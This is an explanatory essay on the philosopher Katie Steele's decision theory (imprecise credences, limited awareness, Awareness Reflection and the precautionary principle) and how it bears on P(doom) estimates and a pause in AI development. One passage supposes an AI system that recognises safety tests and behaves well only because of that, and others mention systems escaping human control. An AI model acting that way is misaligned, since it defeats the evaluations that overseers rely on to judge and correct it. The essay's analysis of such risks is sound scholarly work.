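# Katie Steele's decision theory and reasoning about catastrophic risk from AI

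## What has Katie Steele worked on, and what has she said about AI?

Katie Steele is a philosopher at the Australian National University (ANU) who works on decision theory, the study of how a person or government should choose when unsure what will happen. Her examples come mostly from environmental policy, but they raise general questions: how to act on a serious threat before the science is settled, whether every uncertainty should be represented by a single number, and what to do about outcomes nobody has thought of.

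Arguments about advanced AI run into all of these. Researchers and commentators often state a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called their "P(doom)". There is no series of past cases from which to calculate this probability, and the catastrophe might take a form that nobody has listed. Steele has said very little about AI, but her work gives a careful account of decisions with these features, most of it developed for climate change and conservation.

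According to her ANU profile, Steele held a post in philosophy at the London School of Economics from 2008 to 2016 and then moved to ANU. The earliest paper on LSE's list of her publications, from 2006, is about the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for action against serious possible harm before the science is settled. She was still working on caution in *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation* (Steele 2023), which argues that risk aversion, as people ordinarily understand it, is not a convincing moral reason for choice. Between those two papers, she wrote a good deal about the philosophy of climate science. According to the abstracts on her PhilPeople profile, for example, she and Charlotte Werndl questioned the common view that scientists must not use the same data both to tune a climate model and to confirm it.

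### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists lay out a choice as a table, with the options in rows, the possible states of the world in columns and an outcome in each cell. *Beyond Uncertainty*, the 2021 book Steele wrote with the Stockholm philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, begins with an Australian conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting it by hand.

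| | Moth eats the cactus (credence 0.9) | Moth leaves it alone (credence 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus gone: 10 | Cactus thrives, resources wasted: −2 | 8.8 |
| Go on by hand | Cactus thrives: 0 | Cactus thrives: 0 | 0 |

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The 0.9 is the book's figure. The two columns exclude each other and cover every case she has in mind, so her credences in them must add up to 1. One argument for that rule treats credences as betting odds. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.3 that it won't would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it does and 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she would spend $1.20 to get $1 back.

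The number in each cell is a utility, a measure of how much she values that outcome. These utilities are arbitrary, for illustration. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the credence in its column. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −2) = 8.8, against 0 for carrying on by hand, so according to the theory she should release it.

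It would recommend releasing the moth at much lower credences too. If *p* is her credence that the moth will eat the cactus, releasing it is the better choice when 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is above zero, that is, when *p* is above one sixth. She can therefore decide with only a rough idea of *p*.

The table gives each column a single credence for both rows. This simplification works because whether the moth would eat prickly pear does not depend on whether she releases it. In many other decisions, the choice affects how likely each possibility is. Regulating a dangerous technology, for example, is meant to change how likely harm is, so the calculation needs one credence in harm if the government regulates and another if it does not.

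### Unclear probabilities and missing possibilities

If the moth had eaten the cactus in 90 of 100 similar releases, the conservationist's 0.9 would be close to a known probability, like those in roulette. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their 1947 version of expected utility theory for problems where the probabilities are given. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version and Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version, the decision-maker supplies her own.

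But her evidence may not support a single number. Suppose nobody has released this moth before and the entomologists disagree. She might then report her belief more honestly as an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities. If the range runs from 0.5 to 0.9, every value in it still favours releasing the moth. If it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected utility of releasing the moth runs from −0.8 to 8.8, and she can no longer tell from the table which option is better.

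Steele's interest in this condition goes back at least to a 2007 paper on a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires a credence in black below one third and the second requires one above it, so no single credence fits both. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, Steele found good reasons to represent belief in such a case by a set of probabilities, and held that doing so can make the Ellsberg choices rationally permissible. This requires giving up the axiom that a rational person can always rank any two options.

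She went on to defend imprecise credences in three papers with Seamus Bradley. The best known, from 2014, answers Adam Elga, who had argued that someone with a range of credences could turn down two bets, one after the other, that together guarantee a profit. Bradley and Steele took the real question to be whether such a person can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and argued that she can. Their 2013 paper concerns dilation, in which learning something makes the range wider, and the 2016 one asks whether free evidence can ever be bad for a person with imprecise credences. (Richard Bradley, her co-author on a 2015 paper about climate decisions, is someone else.)

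All this assumes that the table has the right columns. The conservationist has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Suppose she now thinks of this possibility, moves 0.1 of her credence to it from the good outcome, and gives it a utility of −100. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of (0.8 × 10) + (0.1 × −100) + (0.1 × −2) = −2.2, so she should go on pulling up cactus. She could not have learned this by thinking more carefully about the range around 0.9. The moth did eradicate the cactus in the 1920s, but Steele and Stefánsson point out that other pest controls Australians introduced turned out worse.

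Unawareness means leaving a relevant possibility out of a decision because one has not thought of it or cannot conceive of it. Steele and Stefánsson prefer the term "limited awareness", since it comes in degrees. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision as things stand, without more evidence or reflection. Limited awareness therefore covers absent-minded people as well as those whose science lacks the concept. When Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904, they did not consider the climate. On this account, they chose well but missed one of the best reasons for their choice.

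The book presents its project as the next step after Savage and Jeffrey, whose theories make credences personal but still treat the list of states as given. The authors concede that a person can inspect her preferences for contradictions but cannot inspect her mind for what is not in it. They reply that she can still suspect a gap, run experiments that might expose it, and plan for awareness growth, the discovery of possibilities that were missing. They are modest about how far this goes, and do not presume that any rules of rationality for it exist. They also set imprecise credences aside and use single-number credences for simplicity, so anyone who wants to apply Steele's work on both imprecise credences and awareness growth to one problem still has to work out how to combine them.

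In a 2022 paper, Steele and Stefánsson extend the approach to personal life. Laurie Paul had argued that principles of rational choice give no guidance about experiences that transform the person who has them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people expect awareness growth in these cases, and that the principles can be broadened to cover them.

### What she has said about AI

In December 2022 Steele wrote an article on longtermism for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks people now face. William MacAskill, the philosopher who coined the word, had published a book about it that August, and the company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent funder of the movement, had collapsed in November.

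Steele mentions AI while presenting MacAskill's view that some threats could be even worse than climate change. She gives two examples, both as questions: an inescapable tyranny made possible by AI, and an engineered pathogen that wipes out the species. She writes only that these are conceivable, and puts no probability on either. In the same sentence she warns of "a real danger in getting carried away with sci-fi thrills". She thinks longtermists who chase headlines with rash predictions about unfamiliar threats leave the movement wide open to criticism.

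For Steele, the most important thing to predict about a threat is whether people can make it more or less likely, and by what means. Suppose one catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening whatever anyone does, and another has a 2% chance, which an affordable policy would halve. The second is the one to work on, even though the first is far more alarming. A P(doom) figure alone does not show which kind of case AI is.

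She then suggests that less direct strategies, such as building solidarity and strengthening shared institutions, may prepare the world better than projects targeted at particular ills. She calls this "quite plausible" but does not argue for it at length. The idea is close to the book's, because a project against one danger may do nothing about a danger missing from the table, while sound institutions could help with future challenges "however surprising they turn out to be". The idea fits her AI example less well, since an inescapable tyranny would presumably take over the institutions early on.

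Steele thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss longtermism, and she values it for making people examine the reasoning behind their choices. But she sees a big jump from what is possible to what is relevant to an actual decision, and she ends with climate change and biodiversity loss, threats that people already understand quite well. Her remarks are four years old, from around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so they may not reflect her opinion of AI today.

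### Publications, indirect links and citations

Steele appears to have published no paper specifically about AI. There is none among the 24 items LSE lists or the 28 on her PhilPeople profile. The closest is an article she wrote with Nicolas Wüthrich on an automated method for combining medical evidence, in which they argue that it is far from clear how to judge such a system.

Both lists are incomplete and include little from recent years, but the available evidence suggests that her later work is on other topics. The ANU School of Philosophy's *Congratulations to Professor Katie Steele!* (2025) announces a research council grant for work on sustainability and future generations. Her ANU seminar of 28 April 2026 was about lifetime well-being, according to the abstract Luxon (2026) circulated in *PhilSoc*. No interview with her about AI has been found.

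Steele's connections with AI research are indirect. In the acknowledgements to their book, Steele and Stefánsson record that ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project supported her research. OpenGov Asia reported that the project, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, brought philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists together to design AI that reflects "Australian values", with over AU$1.5 million a year for at least three years. The project's support for Steele shows that it had room for general work on decision-making, but it is not evidence of what she thinks about AI, and neither are her colleagues' opinions. The programme for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024), held at ANU, listed three speakers, including Lazar but not Steele.

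The authors also thank a 2020 reading group at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute later invited Steele to give the 2023 lecture on caution. According to the institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2023* (2023), the lecture series is meant to encourage philosophers to study the most effective ways to improve the world.

A passage in the book matters more than either acknowledgement. In it, Steele and Stefánsson call radical technological change a prime example of a situation in which people should be open to awareness growth. In the late 1960s, when scientists sent information between computers the size of small houses, most people could not foresee pocket computers with access to nearly all human knowledge. Early industrialists had no idea that their methods would change the climate. Their extended example is solar geoengineering, but the reasoning readily applies to AI, another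 new technology whose effects are hard to list in advance.

Few writers on AI seem to have used this. Searches for her name among arXiv preprints found one paper, *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), a work of formal logic that cites the encyclopedia entry on decision theory she wrote with Stefánsson. No AI governance paper or report citing her was found, but there may be some, because name searches miss many citations in bibliographies. Her book is used more visibly in the online debate about longtermism, where critics draw on it to question whether anyone can judge the distant effects of reducing existential risk.

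## How should a probability of AI catastrophe allow for unforeseen possibilities?

Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% has probably thought about particular dangers, such as an engineered virus or a system that escapes human control. She may have missed other real dangers, as well as developments that would keep people safe. She can't assign each of these a probability, because she doesn't know what they are, but she can suspect that she has missed some. Much of *Beyond Uncertainty* is about how this suspicion should affect her beliefs.

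### Expansion, refinement and the catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate growing awareness with the example of a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat. At first she considers two possibilities: her rent will go up, or it will stay the same or fall. Then she realises that her landlord might sell the flat and leave her homeless. This is an expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with both of the old ones. Later she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would make a mortgage harder to pay. This is a refinement, because it divides the possibilities on her list into cases where interest rates rise and cases where they don't.

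A person forecasting AI catastrophe who has considered only terrorism and loss of control expands her list of possible catastrophes when she first thinks of a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. She refines the list when she divides loss of control into sudden and gradual cases.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that adding a column to the table for "anything else" works in general as a way to allow for unforeseen possibilities in advance. Several philosophers of science have modelled new theories this way, treating every later discovery as a refinement of that column. But to grasp "all other possibilities", a person would need some idea of the complete set from which to subtract the ones she knows, and she lacks that idea. Many people also do not suspect that they have missed anything, so a catch-all in a model of their reasoning would represent what a wiser observer knows instead of what they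 think.

The authors therefore use a catch-all only for someone who suspects she has missed a possibility, and it stands only for what she suspects. They call it a "subjective" catch-all and label its column "??". De Canson (2024) does not accept their reasons and defends catch-alls in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that standard Bayesian theory can accommodate awareness growth without amendment. On her view, awareness grows by refinement, meaning that a person gets better at telling possibilities apart.

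This dispute matters less for P(doom) than one might expect, because AI is a radically new technology, and Steele and Stefánsson think that is reason enough to suspect that we have overlooked some possibilities. They think we also have reason to suspect this when a situation is at least as complex as those that have surprised people before. A forecaster who has never suspected that she is overlooking anything can leave out the catch-all without breaking their rules, but her estimate may still be far off.

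### Reverse Bayesianism and the surprise party

Suppose the forecaster does think of something new. What should happen to the rest of her credences? The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called Reverse Bayesianism, under which the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. If *A* and *B* are mutually exclusive possibilities that she already knew about, *P* is her old credence and *P*⁺ her new one, then

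*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*)

The rule resembles ordinary learning in reverse. A card player who learns that a face-down card is red rules out spades and clubs, but still thinks hearts and diamonds are equally likely. Similarly, someone who discovers a new possibility should lower the probabilities of the old ones without changing the ratios between them.

Steele and Stefánsson respond with an example. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Then another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not considered. An affair now seems much less likely relative to their being just warm friends. If you had thought an affair four times as likely as warm friendship, Reverse Bayesianism would require you to keep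 that ratio. Yet it seems perfectly rational to change it, because the party would explain what you saw.

A defender of the rule could say that you first became aware of the party, which left the ratio unchanged, and then learned something that changed it. The authors reply that nothing would prompt this learning. The defender might say that the old evidence prompts it, since you now see that evidence differently. But this saves the rule only by making it useless, because it would no longer tell you what to believe once you had thought of the party.

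Suppose an AI forecaster has seen AI systems behave well in tests, and thinks they are nine times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Then it occurs to her that a dangerous system might recognise the tests and behave well for that reason. She can't just give this scenario a small probability and keep the nine-to-one ratio for the rest, because the scenario weakens the evidence for that ratio.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a more modest rule, under which a person who discovers a new possibility should keep the same credences on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. They reject it as a general rule, using a coin example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You believe the tails side of every ten pence coin shows a lion, so before a toss you give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. Then you discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads stays at 0.5 and the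 lion drops to, say, 0.4. Supposing that the coin shows either heads or a lion, your credence in the lion is now 0.4/0.9, about 0.44, but the rule requires 0.5.

They conclude that no general rule fixes how beliefs must change when awareness grows, because no clear boundary separates the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it doesn't. Reverse Bayesianism does hold in the easy cases, where the discovery has no bearing on the comparison. For example, when the tenant realises that her landlord might sell, she learns nothing about whether her new neighbours would be noisy.

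### Awareness Reflection

So a new possibility could move a forecaster's P(doom) a long way in either direction. She can still ask where she expects it to end up. Steele and Stefánsson argue that her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might later have, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to have it:

*P*(*A*) = Σᵢ *P*(*P*⁺ᵢ) × *P*⁺ᵢ(*A*)

Here *P*⁺ᵢ(*A*) is one of the credences in *A* that she might have after becoming more aware, and *P*(*P*⁺ᵢ) is her present credence that she will end up with that one. This is Awareness Reflection. (The authors defend a similar principle for preferences.)

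It applies only if she can list her possible later credences and say how likely each is, though she need not know what she will discover. She must also be certain that nothing will change except her awareness. If she expects to take a mind-altering drug, or to have an experience that overturns her whole way of thinking, she has no reason to defer to her later self. Otherwise she does, because her later self will be just like her except more aware.

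The authors support this with a Dutch book argument, which describes a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose you are planning a day at the beach and suspect that you have overlooked some kind of weather. You think there is a 50% chance that, once you work out what it is, your credence in sun will be 0.4. But your present credence in sun, supposing that this happens, is 0.6. With these figures, a bookmaker can sell you three bets at prices you consider fair:

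- for 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if your later credence is 0.4 and the day is sunny
- for 30 cents, a bet that pays 60 cents if your later credence is not 0.4
- for 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if it is.

You have now spent 70 cents. If your later credence is not 0.4, you collect 60 cents. If it is 0.4, you collect 20 cents and sell the bookmaker a bet that pays him $1 if the day is sunny. He pays you 40 cents for it, which you now think is a fair price. His bet cancels out your first one, so you again end up with 60 cents. Either way, you have lost 10 cents.

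The argument about deferring to your more aware self works without the bets, which are only a way of exposing an inconsistency. It therefore doesn't matter that nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

### A worked example for P(doom)

Steele and Stefánsson do not apply their model to P(doom), and the figures that follow are invented to show how it would work. A forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that AI will develop in one of the ways she has thought of, and 0.2 that something she has not thought of will determine the outcome.

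| | Credence | Chance of catastrophe if so | Contribution to P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scenarios | 0.8 | 7.5% | 6% |
| ?? | 0.2 | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 1 | | 10% |

The catch-all covers unforeseen catastrophes, but also harmless surprises and welcome ones, such as a safety method that nobody has imagined yet. In this example, the harmless and welcome surprises make up 80% of the catch-all.

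Suppose someone's P(doom) is 10%, and she expects that learning what she has missed will change it to either 4% or 16%, with equal probability. She can keep her present figure because it is the average of the two. She then satisfies Awareness Reflection, even though she is sure to violate Reverse Bayesianism because her odds of catastrophe will change either way.

Now suppose she expects her probability to become either 10% or 30%, with equal chance. The average is 20%, so her probability should already be 20%. People often think the real risk must be higher than their estimate because of dangers nobody has foreseen, which makes sense if the estimate covers only known scenarios, like the 7.5% in the table. But if the estimate is meant to be her overall credence, she should already have raised it to allow for those dangers.

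The condition that nothing changes but awareness is easy to overlook. Suppose a machine learning researcher expects to be more worried after reading the literature on AI safety. She should be more worried now if the reason is that she will learn of dangers she had not considered, but not if it is that the essays are persuasive and she rarely reads the replies. The principle is modelled on an older one for ordinary learning, so she can also expect new evidence, such as from the news, as long as she trusts herself to respond to it properly.

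This kind of gap in awareness seems common. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about which possibilities are in the table rather than how likely each one is. The experts who know the concepts aren't necessarily right, since people who were already worried may be more likely to seek them out.

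### Do published estimates leave room for a catch-all?

People who give figures for P(doom) are answering rather different questions. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version that included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so they are unlikely to be representative of other people.

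Other estimates cover a fixed period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean of 5% in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Some estimates are also conditional, such as the 70% within three years that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

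All of these questions are about an outcome, and none specifies how it would come about. An unforeseen catastrophe would count, so respondents can include a catch-all in their estimates, but their answers don't show whether they did. Someone who only adds up the dangers she can think of and someone who also adds an allowance for unforeseen ones can both answer 10%. Researchers could distinguish them by asking for the chance of catastrophe from a list of known scenarios, and then for the overall chance. The forecaster in the table would answer 6% and 10%.

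A single probability also doesn't show how much a person expects to change her mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that, inside an AI lab, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who expects to stay at 10% gives the same answer as someone who expects to move to 4% or 16%. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that the two may act differently if the second dislikes being uncertain about her future beliefs.

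### Is the number for the catch-all arbitrary?

Shendruk objects to P(doom) figures because they sound scientific but have no data behind them. This objection seems strongest for the catch-all's probability, because it is hard to see what that number could be based on if nobody knows what the catch-all contains. The number also has a large effect on P(doom). With the catch-all at 0.2, the forecaster's P(doom) could be anything from 6%, if nothing in it is catastrophic, to 26%, if everything is.

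Others writing on decision theory have raised related doubts. Laurie Paul, who criticises the idea of rational planning for transformative experiences, thinks that people evaluating an outcome unlike anything they have known can consider at most the value of discovery itself. Karni and Vierø, in a later paper that allows for a catch-all, suggest that the value a person gives it reflects how much she likes surprises in general. If nothing else determined that value, two governments with the same evidence could treat the unknown effects of a technology quite differently just because one prime minister liked surprises more.

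Steele and Stefánsson reply that people evaluate vague possibilities all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can take account of "some unusual road incident" without asking whether it would be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. They think a catch-all differs only in degree. A policy-maker considering solar geoengineering, for example, might expect its unforeseen effects to be bad, without knowing what they would be, because major technological changes have had disruptive unforeseen effects before.

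This is a good reply to Paul and to Karni and Vierø, whose doubts were mainly about value. But the difficulty with P(doom) is estimating probabilities, since everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. The forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that something unforeseen will determine the outcome, and how likely the outcome is to be catastrophic if it does.

The historical record is fairly helpful for estimating the first probability, the credence in the catch-all. Past technologies had unforeseen effects, such as climate change and pocket computers, so it would be surprising if AI, of all technologies, had only the effects on today's lists. A credence of 0.2 may well be too low.

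The record is much less helpful for estimating how likely a surprise is to be catastrophic. Some past surprises, such as pocket computers, were on the whole more welcome than others, such as climate change. No technology has yet wiped out humanity, but this is weaker evidence that 20% is far too high than it seems, because nobody would be here to record it if one had. A forecaster can count smaller disasters, which leave survivors, but she then has to guess how often such a disaster would become a total one.

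The timing of unforeseen effects also matters. Scientists identified the greenhouse effect in the 19th century, but its danger became widely known only in the 1970s. If AI follows that pattern, most of its unforeseen effects will come too late to affect Hubinger's estimate, which covers ten years. But the pattern may not apply if AI speeds up its own development.

The comparison with earlier technologies may be doubtful, because an AI system could have goals of its own. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts P(doom) close to 100%, relies partly on this. "We don't know what wants and needs those [AI] agents will come up with," he said at a Sydney conference, according to The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025). His point supports giving a large probability to the catch-all for unforeseen possibilities, and not expecting those possibilities to resemble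 the side effects of coal. But it doesn't show that nearly all of them would be fatal. For that he needs his other premise, that people cannot indefinitely control something much smarter than they are, which concerns a danger already foreseen.

The forecaster can therefore defend giving the catch-all a substantial probability, but her 20% chance of catastrophe within it depends on which past cases she thinks AI resembles. She would do better to publish the two probabilities separately, so that people who prefer other comparisons can replace the 20% with their own figure or range.

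## Does her account of precaution support a pause in AI development?

A probability of catastrophe, even one that allows for surprises, isn't enough to decide what to do about AI. Some people think the uncertainty is itself a reason to stop, and the precautionary principle is the best-known version of that view. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The later Wingspread Statement calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established the causes, and it doesn't require the precautions to be cost-effective.

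Critics say that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, since nobody demands certainty before acting, and that strong versions are self-defeating. A ban on AI could also do serious harm, for example by delaying a treatment for a disease, so a strong enough principle would forbid the ban as well.

### Precaution as a way of framing decisions

Steele (2006), in *The precautionary principle*, avoids this dilemma by arguing that the principle draws attention to parts of good decision-making that lie outside formal decision theory and that people often neglect. Decision theory provides rules for choosing an option from a decision table once someone has drawn up the table. On Steele's reading, the precautionary principle is about how to draw up the table, and it does not compete with standard rules such as maximising expected utility.

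On this advice, the conservationist with the prickly pear should compare releasing the moth with all the feasible alternatives, which might include a targeted chemical or a different insect. Her table should show every outcome that matters, including those that are scientifically uncertain, such as the moth eating native plants. She also has to decide who bears the burden of proof, that is, whether supporters of the moth must show that it is safe or opponents must show that it is dangerous. Steele thinks that the principle settles this, and how much each outcome matters, on the basis of ethical ideals associated with sustainable development.

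On this reading, the principle can show that a government has left an alternative or a danger out of its decision table. Correcting the table may then favour a pause in AI development, but the principle itself can't prescribe one.

### The dispute over coherence

Many supporters go further and want a rule that picks the cautious option. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no such rule is coherent. He started from a version so weak that he thought any supporter would accept it. Under this version, roughly, if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, one should choose the other. He then showed that this rule conflicts with some ordinary conditions on rational choice. The most disputed is that worse prospects elsewhere can exactly balance a lower chance of catastrophe.

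*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) illustrates the balancing condition with figures like these. Suppose only the −10 counts as a catastrophe.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Option B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |

Option B has a lower chance of catastrophe but also a lower chance of the best outcome, and the two changes cancel out. The options are therefore equally good. But A is ten percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe, so if that difference is large enough to count, the precautionary rule makes B better. Both can't be right. (Peterson's own proof needs only comparisons of likelihood, without numbers.)

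Boyer-Kassem rejects the balancing condition. He argues that the point of calling an outcome catastrophic is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for it. He also objects that Peterson's conditions require a list of all possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete, as it was when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer. Peterson maintained in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer each objection, but Boyer-Kassem was not persuaded, as he wrote in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

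The philosopher Daniel Steel (not to be confused with Katie Steele) defends precaution as a decision rule in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Each version of his rule specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence, and a precaution to take when the evidence for that harm meets the standard. In one version, people should phase out or restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. To keep such rules from defeating themselves, Steel requires that a version not also recommend against its own precaution, and that it favour less costly precautions. Katie Steele reviewed the book in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2016.

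Steel objected to Peterson that any exact account of what would balance a greater chance of catastrophe would be arbitrary. Stewart (2024) showed in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the conflict doesn't depend on exactness. It arises if, for even one pair of options, it is acceptable to choose the one with the sufficiently greater, non-negligible risk of catastrophe. Claiming that some values can't be compared doesn't avoid the conflict, because Stewart's proof doesn't assume that they can. Defenders of the rule would have to refuse all such trades, which would be very demanding because even driving to work involves one.

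Stewart is less worried about incomplete lists. He doubts that precaution has any interesting application without some description of the outcomes, but he accepts a vague and provisional one. The "??" column in Steele and Stefánsson's model seems to count as such a description.

Steele's co-author Stefánsson found further problems in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), which considers rules that allow some trade-offs by ignoring small differences in catastrophic risk. Such rules can lead to circular preferences. Suppose a regulator ignores differences of less than one percentage point and has to choose between three AI systems with risks of 1%, 1.6% and 2.2%, each more useful than the one before. She prefers the 1.6% system to the 1% system, and the 2.2% system to the 1.6% system, but she also prefers the 1% system to the 2.2% system because that difference is too big to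 ignore.

She could instead ignore any risk below a fixed level. Stefánsson shows that this avoids the circle but stops her from evaluating policies or products separately. She would have to make a single assessment of everything she will ever consider, which is not feasible.

One can accept these proofs and still defend precaution as a decision rule. Steel told Stefánsson that he takes them to show which conditions of standard decision theory a defender of the rule must reject. Stefánsson says the proofs don't affect Steele's 2006 reading. That reading is the safer basis for an argument about AI, provided that a well-constructed decision table can favour caution.

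### Solar geoengineering

The example of solar geoengineering in *Beyond Uncertainty* shows how it can. Governments might cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to combat climate change, and even an initiative set up to study its governance admits that most possible side effects are unknown.

Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policy-maker who would prefer to go ahead with geoengineering in every case she has thought of. She still decides against it, because she suspects she has missed some possibilities and thinks they could be very bad. Her decision is consistent with expected utility. If the catch-all, which covers the possibilities she has missed, is bad enough under geoengineering compared with doing nothing, it can outweigh the advantage in all the foreseen cases. She needs no special aversion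 to risk, which Steele later argued is not a convincing moral reason.

The same model can favour going ahead. In his 2018 paper, Stefánsson describes a decision-maker who thinks geoengineering makes some unforeseen harm more likely, but judges that the lower likelihood of a global warming catastrophe outweighs this.

### A calculation for AI

Steele and Stefánsson do not apply this model to AI, so the figures here are invented. In this example, a government can either allow companies to deploy a powerful new kind of AI or make them wait. The government has a credence of 0.9 that one of the cases it has foreseen will occur, and 0.1 in the catch-all.

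| | Foreseen cases (0.9) | ?? (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | −80 | 1.0 |
| Wait | 4 | −10 | 2.6 |

Deploying is better in the foreseen cases, but waiting has the higher expected utility, at (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × −10) = 2.6 compared with (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −80) = 1.0 for deploying. The two would be equal if the value of deploying in the catch-all were −64 instead of −80.

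Waiting also has a value in the catch-all, because a pause can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. If that value is −30 instead of −10, waiting scores only 0.6 and the government should deploy. Many arguments for a pause leave this value out and consider only surprises from the technology.

The answer also depends on the credence in the catch-all. With the original values, waiting is the better choice if that credence is above about 8%. If waiting is valued at −30, the threshold rises to about 11%. A government with a credence of 20%, like the forecaster in the previous section, would wait in both cases. Steele and Stefánsson's model therefore permits a pause but does not require one, and fairly small changes in hard-to-estimate numbers can reverse the answer.

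### Would waiting make people more aware?

A pause would be easier to justify if people used it to look for possibilities they had missed. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, the economist John Quiggin (2013) compares the value of becoming aware of a possibility with the value of then learning whether it is true.

His simplest example is a farmer who has never thought of dry years, though they are as likely as wet ones. She plants only for wet years, so she earns 2 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, an average of 1. If she knew about both kinds of year and had a perfect forecast, she would earn 2 every year. Awareness and the forecast are therefore worth 1 together, so any increase in the value of one reduces the value of the other.

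If protecting the crop against drought costs almost nothing, awareness alone is worth nearly 1, because she can protect it every year and earn nearly 2. Awareness alone is worth nothing if every field planted for a dry year is lost in a wet one, because even if she plants some of her land for each, she will still earn an average of 1 until she has the forecast.

By the same reasoning, discovering a new danger from AI during a pause would be most valuable if people could guard against it without giving up much. If the only protection were to give up the technology, they would mainly need evidence about whether the danger was real. Steele and Stefánsson also say that Quiggin's 2016 version of the paper proves that awareness is worth more to people who are more averse to risk. The 2013 version assumes that the person deciding, whether a farmer or anyone else, is neutral about risk.

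None of this shows that a pause would produce much awareness. In the geoengineering example, people expect to discover the side effects by trying geoengineering on a global scale. Some effects of AI may appear only when hundreds of millions of people use it, and a pause would just postpone them. Researchers could find others through testing or small trials. Steele and Stefánsson also recommend scenario planning, in which planners identify the factors that matter most and combine their extreme values. Climate researchers have done this with population growth and technological change. Planners can do this without a pause, though a pause would give people more time to act on the results.

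Suppose the government nevertheless expects to learn a lot. Steele and Stefánsson argue that if it expects to prefer waiting once it is more aware, and nothing else will have changed, it should prefer waiting now. They call this rule Preference Awareness Reflection. A government that broke the rule would be willing to pay now to commit itself to deploying, so that learning more couldn't change its decision. Such a commitment can be sensible for someone who expects to forget something relevant. A father of toddlers, for example, might have a vasectomy because he expects to forget how hard the sleepless nights were. The government doesn't have that reason to commit itself, because it expects to know more later.

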